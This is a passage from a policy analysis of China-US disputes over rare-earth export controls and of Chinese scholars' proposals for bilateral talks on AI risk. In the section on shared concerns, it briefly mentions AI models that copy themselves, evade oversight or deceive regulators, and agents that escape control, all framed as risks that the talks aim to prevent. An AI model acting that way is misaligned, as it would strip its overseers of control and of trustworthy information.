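Qin and Jiang of Fudan (2023) advise China to take advantage of existing disputes between the United States and its partners, such as South Korea's annoyance at an American climate law that denied subsidies to electric cars made abroad. They also want China to support European "strategic autonomy", the idea that Europe should depend less on the United States, and to expand joint research with Europe in fields such as food, biotechnology and climate.

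Some Chinese scholars advise starting cooperation with Washington where the two governments already agree, mainly on climate change and public health, and then extending it to areas such as disaster warning and ocean science. They accept that competition will continue but want the two countries to compete over which can govern itself better and contribute more to the world.

Their most unusual proposal is a bilateral agreement that would let either country take moderate "techno-nationalist" measures, such as excluding foreign organisations on national security grounds or supporting strategic technologies, as long as it did so openly. A mechanism under the United Nations would let each side check what the other was doing.

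Such an agreement would treat some American restrictions as legitimate, which little Chinese writing on chips does. Qin and Jiang probably would not consider the October 2022 rule legitimate, since they describe US policy as a "high-end blockade". The two governments would also have to agree on what "moderate" means, which they have more or less been arguing about since 2022.

### How the mineral controls work

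Lu Feng considered China's market its great weapon, but Beijing's most effective retaliation has used minerals. This is one reason not to attribute Beijing's policy to the scholars who had called for countermeasures. Beijing has also used access to its market. In September 2025, a day after the United States added 23 more Chinese companies to its Entity List, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips.

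Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electric cars and electronics. China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and processes over 90 percent, according to Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues in *Understanding China's Export Controls*, a 2026 report funded by the Dutch foreign ministry. Gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths, are used in semiconductors and optical equipment.

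A company must apply to China's Ministry of Commerce for a licence to export a controlled mineral, and officials decide each case. Even if they approve the licence, a delay can stop a foreign factory that is waiting for magnets. In a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Marina Yue Zhang writes that the licensing introduced in April 2025 forced carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan to suspend production.

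China has introduced three main sets of mineral controls since late 2024, and has since suspended much of what they contain.

| Announced | Main contents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | In principle, no licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite; no dual-use goods for the US military | Mineral and graphite limits suspended until 27 January 2027 |
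| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, whatever the destination | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for processing equipment and technology, and for some battery and graphite materials; controls on certain goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The most ambitious controls covered goods made abroad. From 1 December 2025, a foreign company would have needed China's permission to export certain rare-earth products it had made outside China if Chinese materials on a separate list accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. It would also have needed permission if it had used Chinese rare-earth technology to make them.

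The package also widened the definition of exporting technology. Under Chinese export control law, a company that teaches a controlled refining process to a foreign engineer in Shanghai has exported it, even though nothing has crossed a border. American law has a similar concept, the "deemed export".

### Cui Fan's defence of the October 2025 rules

American officials called the October package an unexpected escalation. Cui Fan, a trade law specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, replied in a blog post later that month, translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. He belongs to an expert group that advises the Ministry of Commerce, which wrote the rules, so he was not neutral.

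Cui first argues from the order of events that China's controls were reciprocal. After Chinese and American negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September, Washington introduced about 20 new restrictions in under a month, by his count. The largest was the 50 percent rule, which he estimates raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from about 1,100 to many thousands. China announced its own controls ten days later, including a 50 percent ownership rule.

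Cui also argues that China copied American methods but used them more sparingly. The United States has long claimed authority over foreign goods that contain enough controlled American material, usually with a threshold of 25 percent. In Cui's account, Washington lowered that threshold to zero for China in October 2022. China controlled about 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 for the United States, and China's list of restricted foreign organisations had just 82 names.

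Counting items is a poor way to measure restraint, however. Controls on seven rare earths were enough to stop car factories on three continents, while controls on hundreds of products that buyers can easily get elsewhere might have little effect. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that a matching American measure would require licences for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with American technology.

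Cui replied by asking whether Washington would prefer China to follow US practice, with easy licences for friendly countries and a presumption of denial for hostile ones. He has a point about double standards, but he doesn't answer Doshi's objection about how far the rule reached. Doshi's comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the Chinese rule covered only certain rare-earth products.

A senior American official told the *Financial Times* that China could not possibly have designed such a complicated system in two weeks. Cui largely agrees. He traces the system to a 2019 Communist Party decision that called for laws that apply beyond China's borders. China passed its Export Control Law in 2020, and a regulation that took effect in December 2024 gave the ministry the specific power it used in October 2025.

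This weakens his case that the package was a response to the 50 percent rule. The American rule can explain the timing, and probably why Beijing included an ownership rule of its own, but Chinese officials had been preparing most of the system for years.

Cui emphasizes that neither the April nor the October rare-earth rules named the United States. He says Beijing did this deliberately to keep room for dialogue. There may also be a legal reason, since the WTO ruled in 2014 against earlier Chinese limits on rare-earth exports.

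This was a political weakness, because a rule that applies to everyone also hurts countries that have done nothing to China, including the American allies that Gu Xueming and Liu Yiming hoped to win over. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quickly took advantage of this. He said that China was taking on the world and called on allies to unite against it, much as Gu Wenjun had feared in 2023. China has since used rare earths directly against Japan, an American ally. In a January 2026 editorial, the South Korean newspaper Financial News described this retaliation and worried about the pressure on South Korea to take sides.

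Cui wanted the two governments to borrow three practices from trade negotiations. Under a "standstill", neither side introduces new restrictions before or during talks. A "rollback" gradually removes existing ones, and a "ratchet" prevents either side from bringing them back after an agreement. A standstill would have ruled out both the 50 percent rule and China's response to it.

The economist Yao Yang proposed an exchange in Sinification's *Yao Yang on China's Leverage in the US Trade War (Part 3)*. China would license rare earths for civilian use only, perhaps with on-site inspections of American manufacturers, and the United States would relax its chip controls in return. Washington doubts that it can tell civilian from military buyers in China, so it would presumably want inspections there too, and both militaries would probably dislike the arrangement.

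### The Busan truce

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, three weeks after China announced its new controls. Bruegel's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2025) reports that the United States halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, to 10 percent, and suspended the 50 percent rule. China agreed to buy American soybeans again and to postpone its controls on the five additional rare earths.

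The two governments described the deal differently. Kalwasiński (2025), in *Spotkanie Trump–Xi. Kruchy rozejm na niejasnych warunkach*, an analysis for a Warsaw think tank, notes that Beijing announced only a one-year suspension of the October measures. The White House said China had also promised to give general licences to American buyers and their suppliers, in effect lifting mineral restrictions dating back to 2023.

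Marina Yue Zhang thinks China gave up little, because it suspended controls that had not yet taken effect and kept the April licensing system, which had caused the damage. This is nearly right, but according to Cui the controls on rare-earth technology had taken effect immediately.

Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, had already concluded that using minerals as leverage worked. Sinification's *Jin Canrong on the "Peace Disease" among China's Elite (Part 1)* calls him a famous "firebrand". Asia Business Daily's *Trump and Xi Resume Phone Talks* reports that when the two leaders spoke by phone in June 2025, Jin wrote that Trump had been eager to talk even while threatening China.

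According to Deepak (2025), in *Busan truce and China's new order*, Jin took a more modest view of the Busan meeting, expecting the two sides to "talk a bit, delay a bit" and then do it again, without reaching a grand bargain. Other Chinese commentators, Deepak writes, saw the meeting as American recognition of China's new standing. Jin thought retaliation had given China more time, which is useful as it tries to build its own lithography machines.

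His forecast has held up well so far. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October controls by two months, a day before it was due to expire (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes both governments as formalising an extension of the truce. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths never stopped.

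On 24 November, China also extended the suspension of its limits on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January. Both sets of controls could therefore return within weeks of each other.

### Whether retaliation worked

China's leverage over minerals probably made some US export controls negotiable. The best evidence is the talks in London in June 2025. Until then, according to Cui, Washington had insisted that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation. In the London deal, China agreed to grant rare-earth licences in return for relief from several restrictions, including those on chip design software. It is hard to see what besides minerals would have made American officials discuss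 export controls.

The US concessions China won in return are less impressive. Cui cites foreign media reports that Washington had restricted the design software because China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. If so, Chinese retaliation led to an American countermeasure, which the London deal then removed. Washington agreed to suspend the 50 percent rule about a month after introducing it. The H20 ban lasted about three months, and Nvidia had its own reasons to fight it.

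In each case, the United States withdrew a recent measure but kept the main controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The evidence therefore supports the claim that China can use minerals to reverse some new restrictions, but not that it can use them to remove the older ones.

The H200 may be an exception, because it fell under the older controls and Trump announced the change less than six weeks after Busan. But Washington also wanted its share of the revenue, and Beijing has limited imports of the chip, which would be strange if it had fought for access to it.

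Cui thought that Chinese officials had hoped for looser chip controls until about July or August 2025, then became more concerned with the security of American chips and with protecting Chinese manufacturers from competition. If he is right, Beijing may no longer have wanted looser controls, so the number of American chips reaching China is a poor measure of whether retaliation succeeded.

American pressure also helps explain the truce. Trump had threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Four days before the summit, Bessent said he expected China to hold back its rare-earth controls and the United States to drop the tariff, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. and China Move to Withdraw Rare Earth Controls and 100% Tariffs*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Between Tactical Easing and Strategic Confrontation* argues that both governments had found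 a long confrontation increasingly costly.

Brasil de Fato's *Strict reciprocity and rare earths* (2025) gives China's policy of answering every measure in kind much of the credit for the deal, but also reports a suspicion that Washington was trying to gain time to build up its own industry. These explanations are compatible. In Asia Business Daily's *Wendy Cutler*, American specialists with no obvious reason to favour Beijing also judged that rare earths had strengthened China's bargaining position.

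Retaliation has been less successful as a deterrent. On 19 November 2026, while the truce was in force and China could still reinstate its suspended mineral controls, BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Five days later, China extended the suspension anyway. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interpreted this as an effort to avoid escalation after a summit between Trump and Xi the week before. The two leaders may have agreed on the extension before the American rule appeared. Even so, the threat of renewed mineral controls did not stop Washington from adding a major chip control, and Beijing chose not to carry out that threat in response.

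Qiao-Franco and colleagues find that Chinese commentators focus on the harm from foreign export controls and seldom discuss what China's own controls cost Chinese exporters. In a chapter of their report, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and Wang Chong of Sichuan University describe China's posture as defensive in chips and offensive in rare earths. According to the report's summary of that chapter, China's response encourages other countries to adopt export controls and may erode the global exchange of technology.

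Chinese controls on minerals should win customers for producers elsewhere, just as American sanctions did for Chinese toolmakers. Every carmaker that had to stop a production line in 2025 now has a reason to pay more for magnets from outside China. New mines and refineries take years to build, but they are probably easier to build than an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, so China's advantage in minerals may not last as long as America's in chips.

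## Which analysts favoured talks with the United States on AI risk

Some of the institutions whose researchers accused Washington of containment also have people who favour talks with Americans on AI risk, meaning serious harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident, military use or loss of human control. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has the longest record of such talks, which it began three years before the chip rules. Scholars at Fudan, CICIR and CASS also called for talks, mostly in 2026, as the two governments prepared to resume an official dialogue.

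### Eleven rounds between Tsinghua and Brookings

CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In Track II, experts and former officials meet without negotiating for their governments. By January 2025 they had held eleven rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Several participants described the results that month in a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The Minderoo Foundation funds the project.

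Xiao Qian of CISS said that Brookings had proposed the talks to Fu Ying after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks on the American side, worried about an arms race. If each country assumes that the other doesn't understand how AI fails and will cut corners on safety, both have a reason to cut corners themselves. To address this, each team wrote memos before the early rounds on how AI systems can fail, so that each could see how much the other already knew.

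They then discussed how AI-enabled weapons identify targets and whether the weapons can comply with international law. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford designed war games about accidents, including one in which an AI-enabled conventional weapon goes off by mistake. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Chinese and American players sat on the same teams. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai, recalled that nobody in the games wanted events to get out of control and almost everyone wanted to keep a human in charge.

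The most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, which the two teams published in August 2024. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined through the working group that wrote it, said the group looked for agreed definitions and also tried to work out why Chinese and American experts define terms such as "meaningful human control" differently. That is useful if the two militaries ever have to interpret each other's statements quickly, but nobody on the panel said whether either military uses the glossary.

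In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said the experts had already agreed on this aim and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. This is the participants' biggest claim, but the order of events doesn't prove that they influenced the presidents. According to CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a translated article by two Tsinghua researchers, an American declaration on military AI had contained a similar commitment in February 2023, before a revised version dropped it. So the American government didn't need Brookings to come up with the idea. The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, where Chinese participants could tell officials what the Americans would probably accept,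 but the panel offered no evidence of this.

Xiao thought the experts had met their original goal of building understanding among themselves, but that tension between China and the United States had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". New sanctions made it harder to hold the talks.

The two teams also differed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every area. The moderator, Ryan Hass of Brookings, had found the Chinese side more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or ever. Lu said the methods then in use would not lead to it. Dong thought many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years but doubted that large language models were the only route, and Xiao described a fierce debate inside China. The difference affects the agenda because an expert who doubts that AI will soon make strategic decisions has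 less reason to discuss losing control of it and more reason to discuss routine errors in ordinary military software.

### An agenda from January 2024

Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng wanted the United States and China to start their official dialogue on AI as soon as possible, and they proposed topics for it. Their article, which has been translated, appeared in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs* on 1 January 2024, about six weeks after Biden and Xi had agreed near San Francisco to set up the dialogue.

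They divided AI risks into traditional security, which is mostly military, and non-traditional security, which covers crime, terrorism and social harm. On the military side, they suggested that both countries voluntarily say more about their positions on military AI and discuss how to prevent and manage crises and avoid an arms race. They did not expect agreement on arms control soon. In their view, Washington had dropped the nuclear commitment from its declaration because nuclear forces are sensitive, AI is widely used and inspection is difficult.

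They saw more room for agreement on the civilian side. The two governments could try to write a common text on basic principles, since both already wanted humans to control machines and both opposed discrimination in AI products. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 could serve as a starting point. The governments could also compare their domestic rules and ways of detecting AI-generated videos and text, and work together against criminals and terrorists. Finally, they could avoid misusing export controls to disrupt the AI supply chain.

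That item is a trade complaint rather than an AI risk, and the only one on the list that would mainly require the United States to change its behaviour. But Wang and Zhu didn't make it a condition for discussing anything else.

Wang and Zhu's expectations about military topics have not held up very well. The clearest common position since then concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in other military decisions, though China's account of their meeting did not mention this. The two governments have not announced a joint text on civilian principles. However, Wang and Zhu were writing about arms control with inspections, which is much harder to agree on than a summit statement that requires no verification.

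They also wrote that the idea of a super-intelligent AI wiping out humanity had a touch of science fiction and romanticism, but they still supported talks, partly because the public expected major powers to prevent a loss of control.

### What official documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects for talks by comparing what each country's government and companies had already written. In April 2024 the team, based mostly at British and American institutions, collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports that accompanied new AI models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two authors then independently rated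 the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI content; testing models, including by simulated attack |
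| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; legal liability; trial schemes; limits on inputs such as data and computing power |

The two countries agree most strongly on the least contentious subjects, such as the need for AI to be reliable. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a chemical weapon, matters more for talks on AI risk, but it is less consistent than its "moderate" rating suggests.

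A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-designed chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 document, but removed the reference from a later draft. A state-linked Chinese research academy tested whether models would produce information about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden administration's concern in its 2023 order on AI was how much easier AI would make it to build a chemical or biological weapon than the internet already does. A model that refuses to name a banned chemical could pass the Chinese test and still help an expert build a weapon, so officials from the two countries could agree that "testing for chemical risks" is important and mean different things.

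The study also found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much more discussion of this in the United States.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep such models from terrorists and criminals. They would leave commercial safety standards to technical bodies. For unofficial talks, they suggest subjects on which the documents overlap strongly, such as using AI to evaluate other AI. One possible venue is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes Chinese and American scientists. One of these meetings, in Beijing, produced a statement proposing "red lines" that AI should never cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators.

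The American half of the comparison is badly out of date because nine executive-branch documents supplied 161 of its 189 passages, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The study also excluded think-tank reports, so it shows what Chinese officials and companies had written, not what Chinese scholars wanted. The researchers add that a topic on which two countries agree isn't necessarily the one they most need to discuss. In a negotiation, they may well have more need to discuss the topics on which they disagree.

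### What scholars proposed around the May 2026 summit

The official talks that Wang and Zhu had hoped for took place once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then stopped for two years. They resumed because of President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and President Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The announcement gave no agenda.

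The Americans were not much clearer. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Trump saying that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, and shortly afterwards that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more specific. He wanted the two countries to find ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he mentioned the jump in ability that came with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

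Several Chinese scholars published their own proposals during the week of the summit, before the announcement. AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, summarises them in its issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Xiao, writing the day before Trump arrived, considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She preferred talks on narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same danger. AI can give criminals and terrorists abilities in hacking and biology that only states used to have. A malfunctioning AI system could also look like a deliberate attack, and the affected government might respond before anyone found the fault. For such cases she proposed a way for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, joint or parallel exercises, a shared vocabulary, and exchanges between specialists on how to test models.

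Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear principle that Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima to Britain, France and Russia, and to make it more detailed between China and the United States. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses were unacceptable. The Lima statement has a real gap here, because a president who has only minutes to decide whether to launch and relies on an AI system's judgement that missiles are on the way is still formally in control. Sun also listed civilian topics, including AI agents that escape control, deepfakes and the effect of AI on jobs.

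In a podcast on 26 May, Xiao also discussed the agreement with Lu Chuanying, by then at Tongji University in Shanghai; Yao Xu of Fudan, secretary-general of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance; and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute. The show notes, in Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), list the danger of building AI into early-warning and command systems, the safety of the most advanced models and the governance of open-source AI. They also include the view that dialogue can make policy more predictable while the two countries compete. The notes don't attribute these points to particular speakers, so they are better evidence of the group's agenda than of Lu's or Yao's own opinions.

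In the 2025 webinar, Lu said he thought AI safety was a more promising subject than cyberspace because it is more technical and no country wants its AI to get out of control. Governments have spent years on rules for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but compliance is hard to verify, so countries accuse one another of cheating. Lu's reasoning applies better to exchanges on how to test a model than to weapons, because a promise to keep a human in charge of a drone is about as hard to verify as a promise not to hack.

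A day before the podcast, Fudan University (2026) published its center's analysis of the summit. The center called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

### Containment and talks in the same author

At least one analyst who described the American controls as containment also favours talks on AI risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan compared US technology policy to warfare in her 2025 paper with Wang Biye. In May 2026, the day after Trump arrived in Beijing, she argued for shared guardrails, saying that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become.

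Cai wanted the two countries to exchange safety incident reports and model-testing methods, among other things. She thought official talks should concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of AI in nuclear command. But she set conditions. According to AI Safety in China, China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessments and reviews that the United States had defined on its own. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

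Someone can consistently believe that Washington wants to hold China back and that a misread accident could start a war neither government wants. Siddiqui and colleagues make a similar point using the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. Suspicion of American motives mostly changes the terms an author would want for talks, including assurance that the information China shares about its models won't be used in the next set of export controls.

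CICIR has published both positions, though perhaps not from the same people. Its technology institute wrote in May 2025 that American controls would "only tighten, never loosen". A year later, on the first day of Trump's visit, CICIR published an essay on how the two countries could coexist. AI Safety in China reports that the essay cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey by international experts, and pointed to Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead an effective response.

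This is a much more alarmed view of AI than Wang and Zhu expressed in 2024. One essay can't establish that opinion at CICIR has shifted, but because the institute has ties to the security ministry, the essay is some evidence that concern about AI risk in China extends beyond internationally minded professors.

Zhao Hai, who directs a programme on international politics at CASS, is the clearest supporter of talks there. At Davos in January 2026 he called for the official AI dialogue to resume, four months before the two presidents agreed to do so. CASS's law centre also has a Track II dialogue with Yale Law School. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest using it to compare methods such as registering AI models or limiting the computing power used to train them.

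Qin and Jiang of Fudan, who called American policy a blockade, also advised working with Washington in general, but they wanted to begin with climate change and public health rather than AI.

### Talks between two governments or rules from the UN

Chinese writers often support "global governance" of AI through the United Nations, which is different from supporting talks with Washington. At the UN, China is one of more than 190 members and can expect sympathy from many developing countries. In bilateral talks, it has to deal with the country that is restricting its access to chips, and possibly tell that country about accidents involving Chinese AI.

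In September 2026, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that the UN should be the "main channel" and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

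| Author | What the two governments should discuss | Role for other countries | View of the chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, Tsinghua | Military crises, basic principles, crime | UN already central to talks on military AI | Asked both sides not to misuse export controls |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Incidents, testing, joint exercises | Her May 2026 proposals were bilateral | Reports the containment charge without endorsing it |
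| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | Limits on AI in nuclear command | Bring in other nuclear powers, then the UN | No clear position |
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | A short list of serious dangers, on equal terms | Include the Global South | Containment |
| CICIR essay, May 2026 | Loss of control, strategic stability | China and the US should lead the rest | Another CICIR institute called them containment |

Sun and the CICIR essay treat bilateral talks as the first step towards wider rules. Meserole argues for this order on the grounds that useful norms on nuclear weapons began between two countries and then spread. Cai is more worried that a few technological powers will form a closed club. Her concern is hard to reconcile with quick results, because two governments can set up a channel for reporting incidents in a few months, while almost nothing at the UN moves that fast.

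The table lists only analysts who clearly want bilateral talks with the United States. It omits scholars who mention only the UN, since they may not object to bilateral talks but haven't shown that they want them.

### What the official dialogue has done

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they took about four months to begin. On 24 September 2026 the Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism; the Geneva meeting was separate. The ministry did not say what the negotiators had discussed.

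Xi visited the United States that same week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence, although experts from the two countries had spent years on a shared glossary.

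The incident channel resembles Xiao and Cai's May proposal, but the resemblance is weak evidence that they influenced it. A hotline is an obvious idea for any two governments that fear a misunderstanding, and American specialists wanted one too. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested beginning with "selective sharing", with each government giving limited information about incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Lewis, another American analyst, thought arms control was the wrong model for now, partly because negotiators lacked the data for it.

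On 10 November Bessent described plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen, where the two governments would share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place. In an opinion piece published by *Caixin* on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month and argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release an AI system.

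Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying both that humans take part in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" starts without a human. These rules differ, because a drone that chooses its own targets during an operation that a general has approved would break the first and satisfy the second.

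The Chinese account also differs. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent may have described a private agreement accurately, but until both governments publish the same wording, it is safer to treat this as a shared principle than as a commitment with a definite scope.

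By early December 2026, the official dialogue had produced at least one meeting, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and a broad statement about human control. Neither government has published rules for the channel, such as which incidents to report and how quickly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether the people in the room are typical

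One objection is that organisers choose Track II participants for their openness, so the participants' enthusiasm reveals little about Chinese opinion. People who think that talking to Americans is pointless are unlikely to do it for five years. Xiao said the dialogue had survived partly because the teams shared a belief that the subject was important. Repeated meetings with the same people, including dinners that Meserole considered important for building trust, probably make participants more open still. The speakers were also unlikely to call the project a failure in a public webinar with the funder present.

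The objection is right about the dialogue with Brookings, because agreement there is evidence only of what willing experts can agree on. Xiao said that nearly 30 Chinese experts had contributed in some way. That is a respectable number for a new field, but a small part of the Chinese foreign policy community.

Support from analysts outside the dialogue is stronger evidence, especially Cai's, because she is also harshly critical of American policy, and CICIR's, because an institute linked to the security ministry is unlikely to trust Washington too much. But their articles came out during the week of the summit. AI Safety in China notes that the *People's Daily* had described AI safety as a challenge shared with the United States just before Trump arrived. By then, Chinese scholars who supported talks were agreeing with the Party's own newspaper, and would have taken a risk by opposing talks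 in print. Wang and Zhu were in a similar position in January 2024, since Xi had already agreed to an official dialogue.

The best evidence that analysts favoured talks comes from periods when supporting them was less convenient. CISS began its talks in 2019, when no official AI dialogue existed, and continued them as relations deteriorated. Zhao Hai called for the official dialogue to resume during its two-year freeze. Both did more than follow an official announcement, though neither was dissenting, because Beijing had never ruled out talks.

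In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips, though Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on human control. If Chinese scholars keep calling for the incident channel as the restriction takes effect, that will be stronger evidence of their support than what they wrote in May.

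## Whether chip controls belong in talks on AI risk

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on progress on another. China would have linked AI risk to chips if it had refused to discuss AI accidents until Washington sold it better processors. A government can demand looser chip controls as a condition for talking at all or for making safety commitments. It can also raise chips as one agenda item and keep talking whatever the answer, or leave chips to other officials and discuss AI risk separately.

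No named Chinese analyst appears to have made looser chip controls a condition for talks on AI risk. The closest to doing so were unnamed policy analysts in Geopolitechs' May 2026 newsletter article *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, who found it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington kept tightening its limits on computing power. Someone with those doubts could still take part in talks. The economist Yao Yang did propose a deal to loosen chip controls, but in exchange for rare earths rather than talks.

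Several analysts treat chips as an agenda item rather than a precondition for talks. Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua included restraint in export controls on their list of topics in January 2024, but did not make discussion of the other topics depend on it. Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, research assistants at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, came closer to setting a condition in May 2026, when they called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. But they expected technical consultations in stages rather than a general relaxation, and they did not say what China should do if Washington failed the test. Cai Cuihong of Fudan set conditions for how the talks should treat China, not for access to chips.

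Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua come closest to separating chip controls from talks on AI risk. Their May 2026 proposals on AI incidents and nuclear command didn't depend on chip policy. But neither is known for arguing that negotiators must keep chips out of the talks, and most people who explicitly argue this are American.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired them with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council. China also sent officials from its ministries and agencies for science, economic planning, industry and the internet. The US team included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules.

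The Chinese Foreign Ministry called its AI exchanges with the US "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). It also said that China had taken a firm stance against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The newspaper's report of the statement does not mention chips. Reuters had reported earlier that month that Washington was also considering controls on the most advanced AI models, so the complaint may have covered both chip and model controls.

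The US described the talks as "candid and constructive". According to Geopolitechs' summary of the US account, American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and said that open lines of communication on AI risk were part of managing competition responsibly. The two governments did not issue a joint statement or announce any projects.

Two Chinese analysts presented the complaint as compatible with cooperation. Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University told Global Times that China had pointed out improper American behaviour because it wanted relations stable enough for AI to benefit everyone. Lü Xiang of CASS did not expect American hardliners to change, but said that China still hoped to work with the United States. Both spoke to the Party-owned newspaper the day after the talks, so their comments are better evidence of how Beijing wanted people to see its approach than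 of what specialists thought of it.

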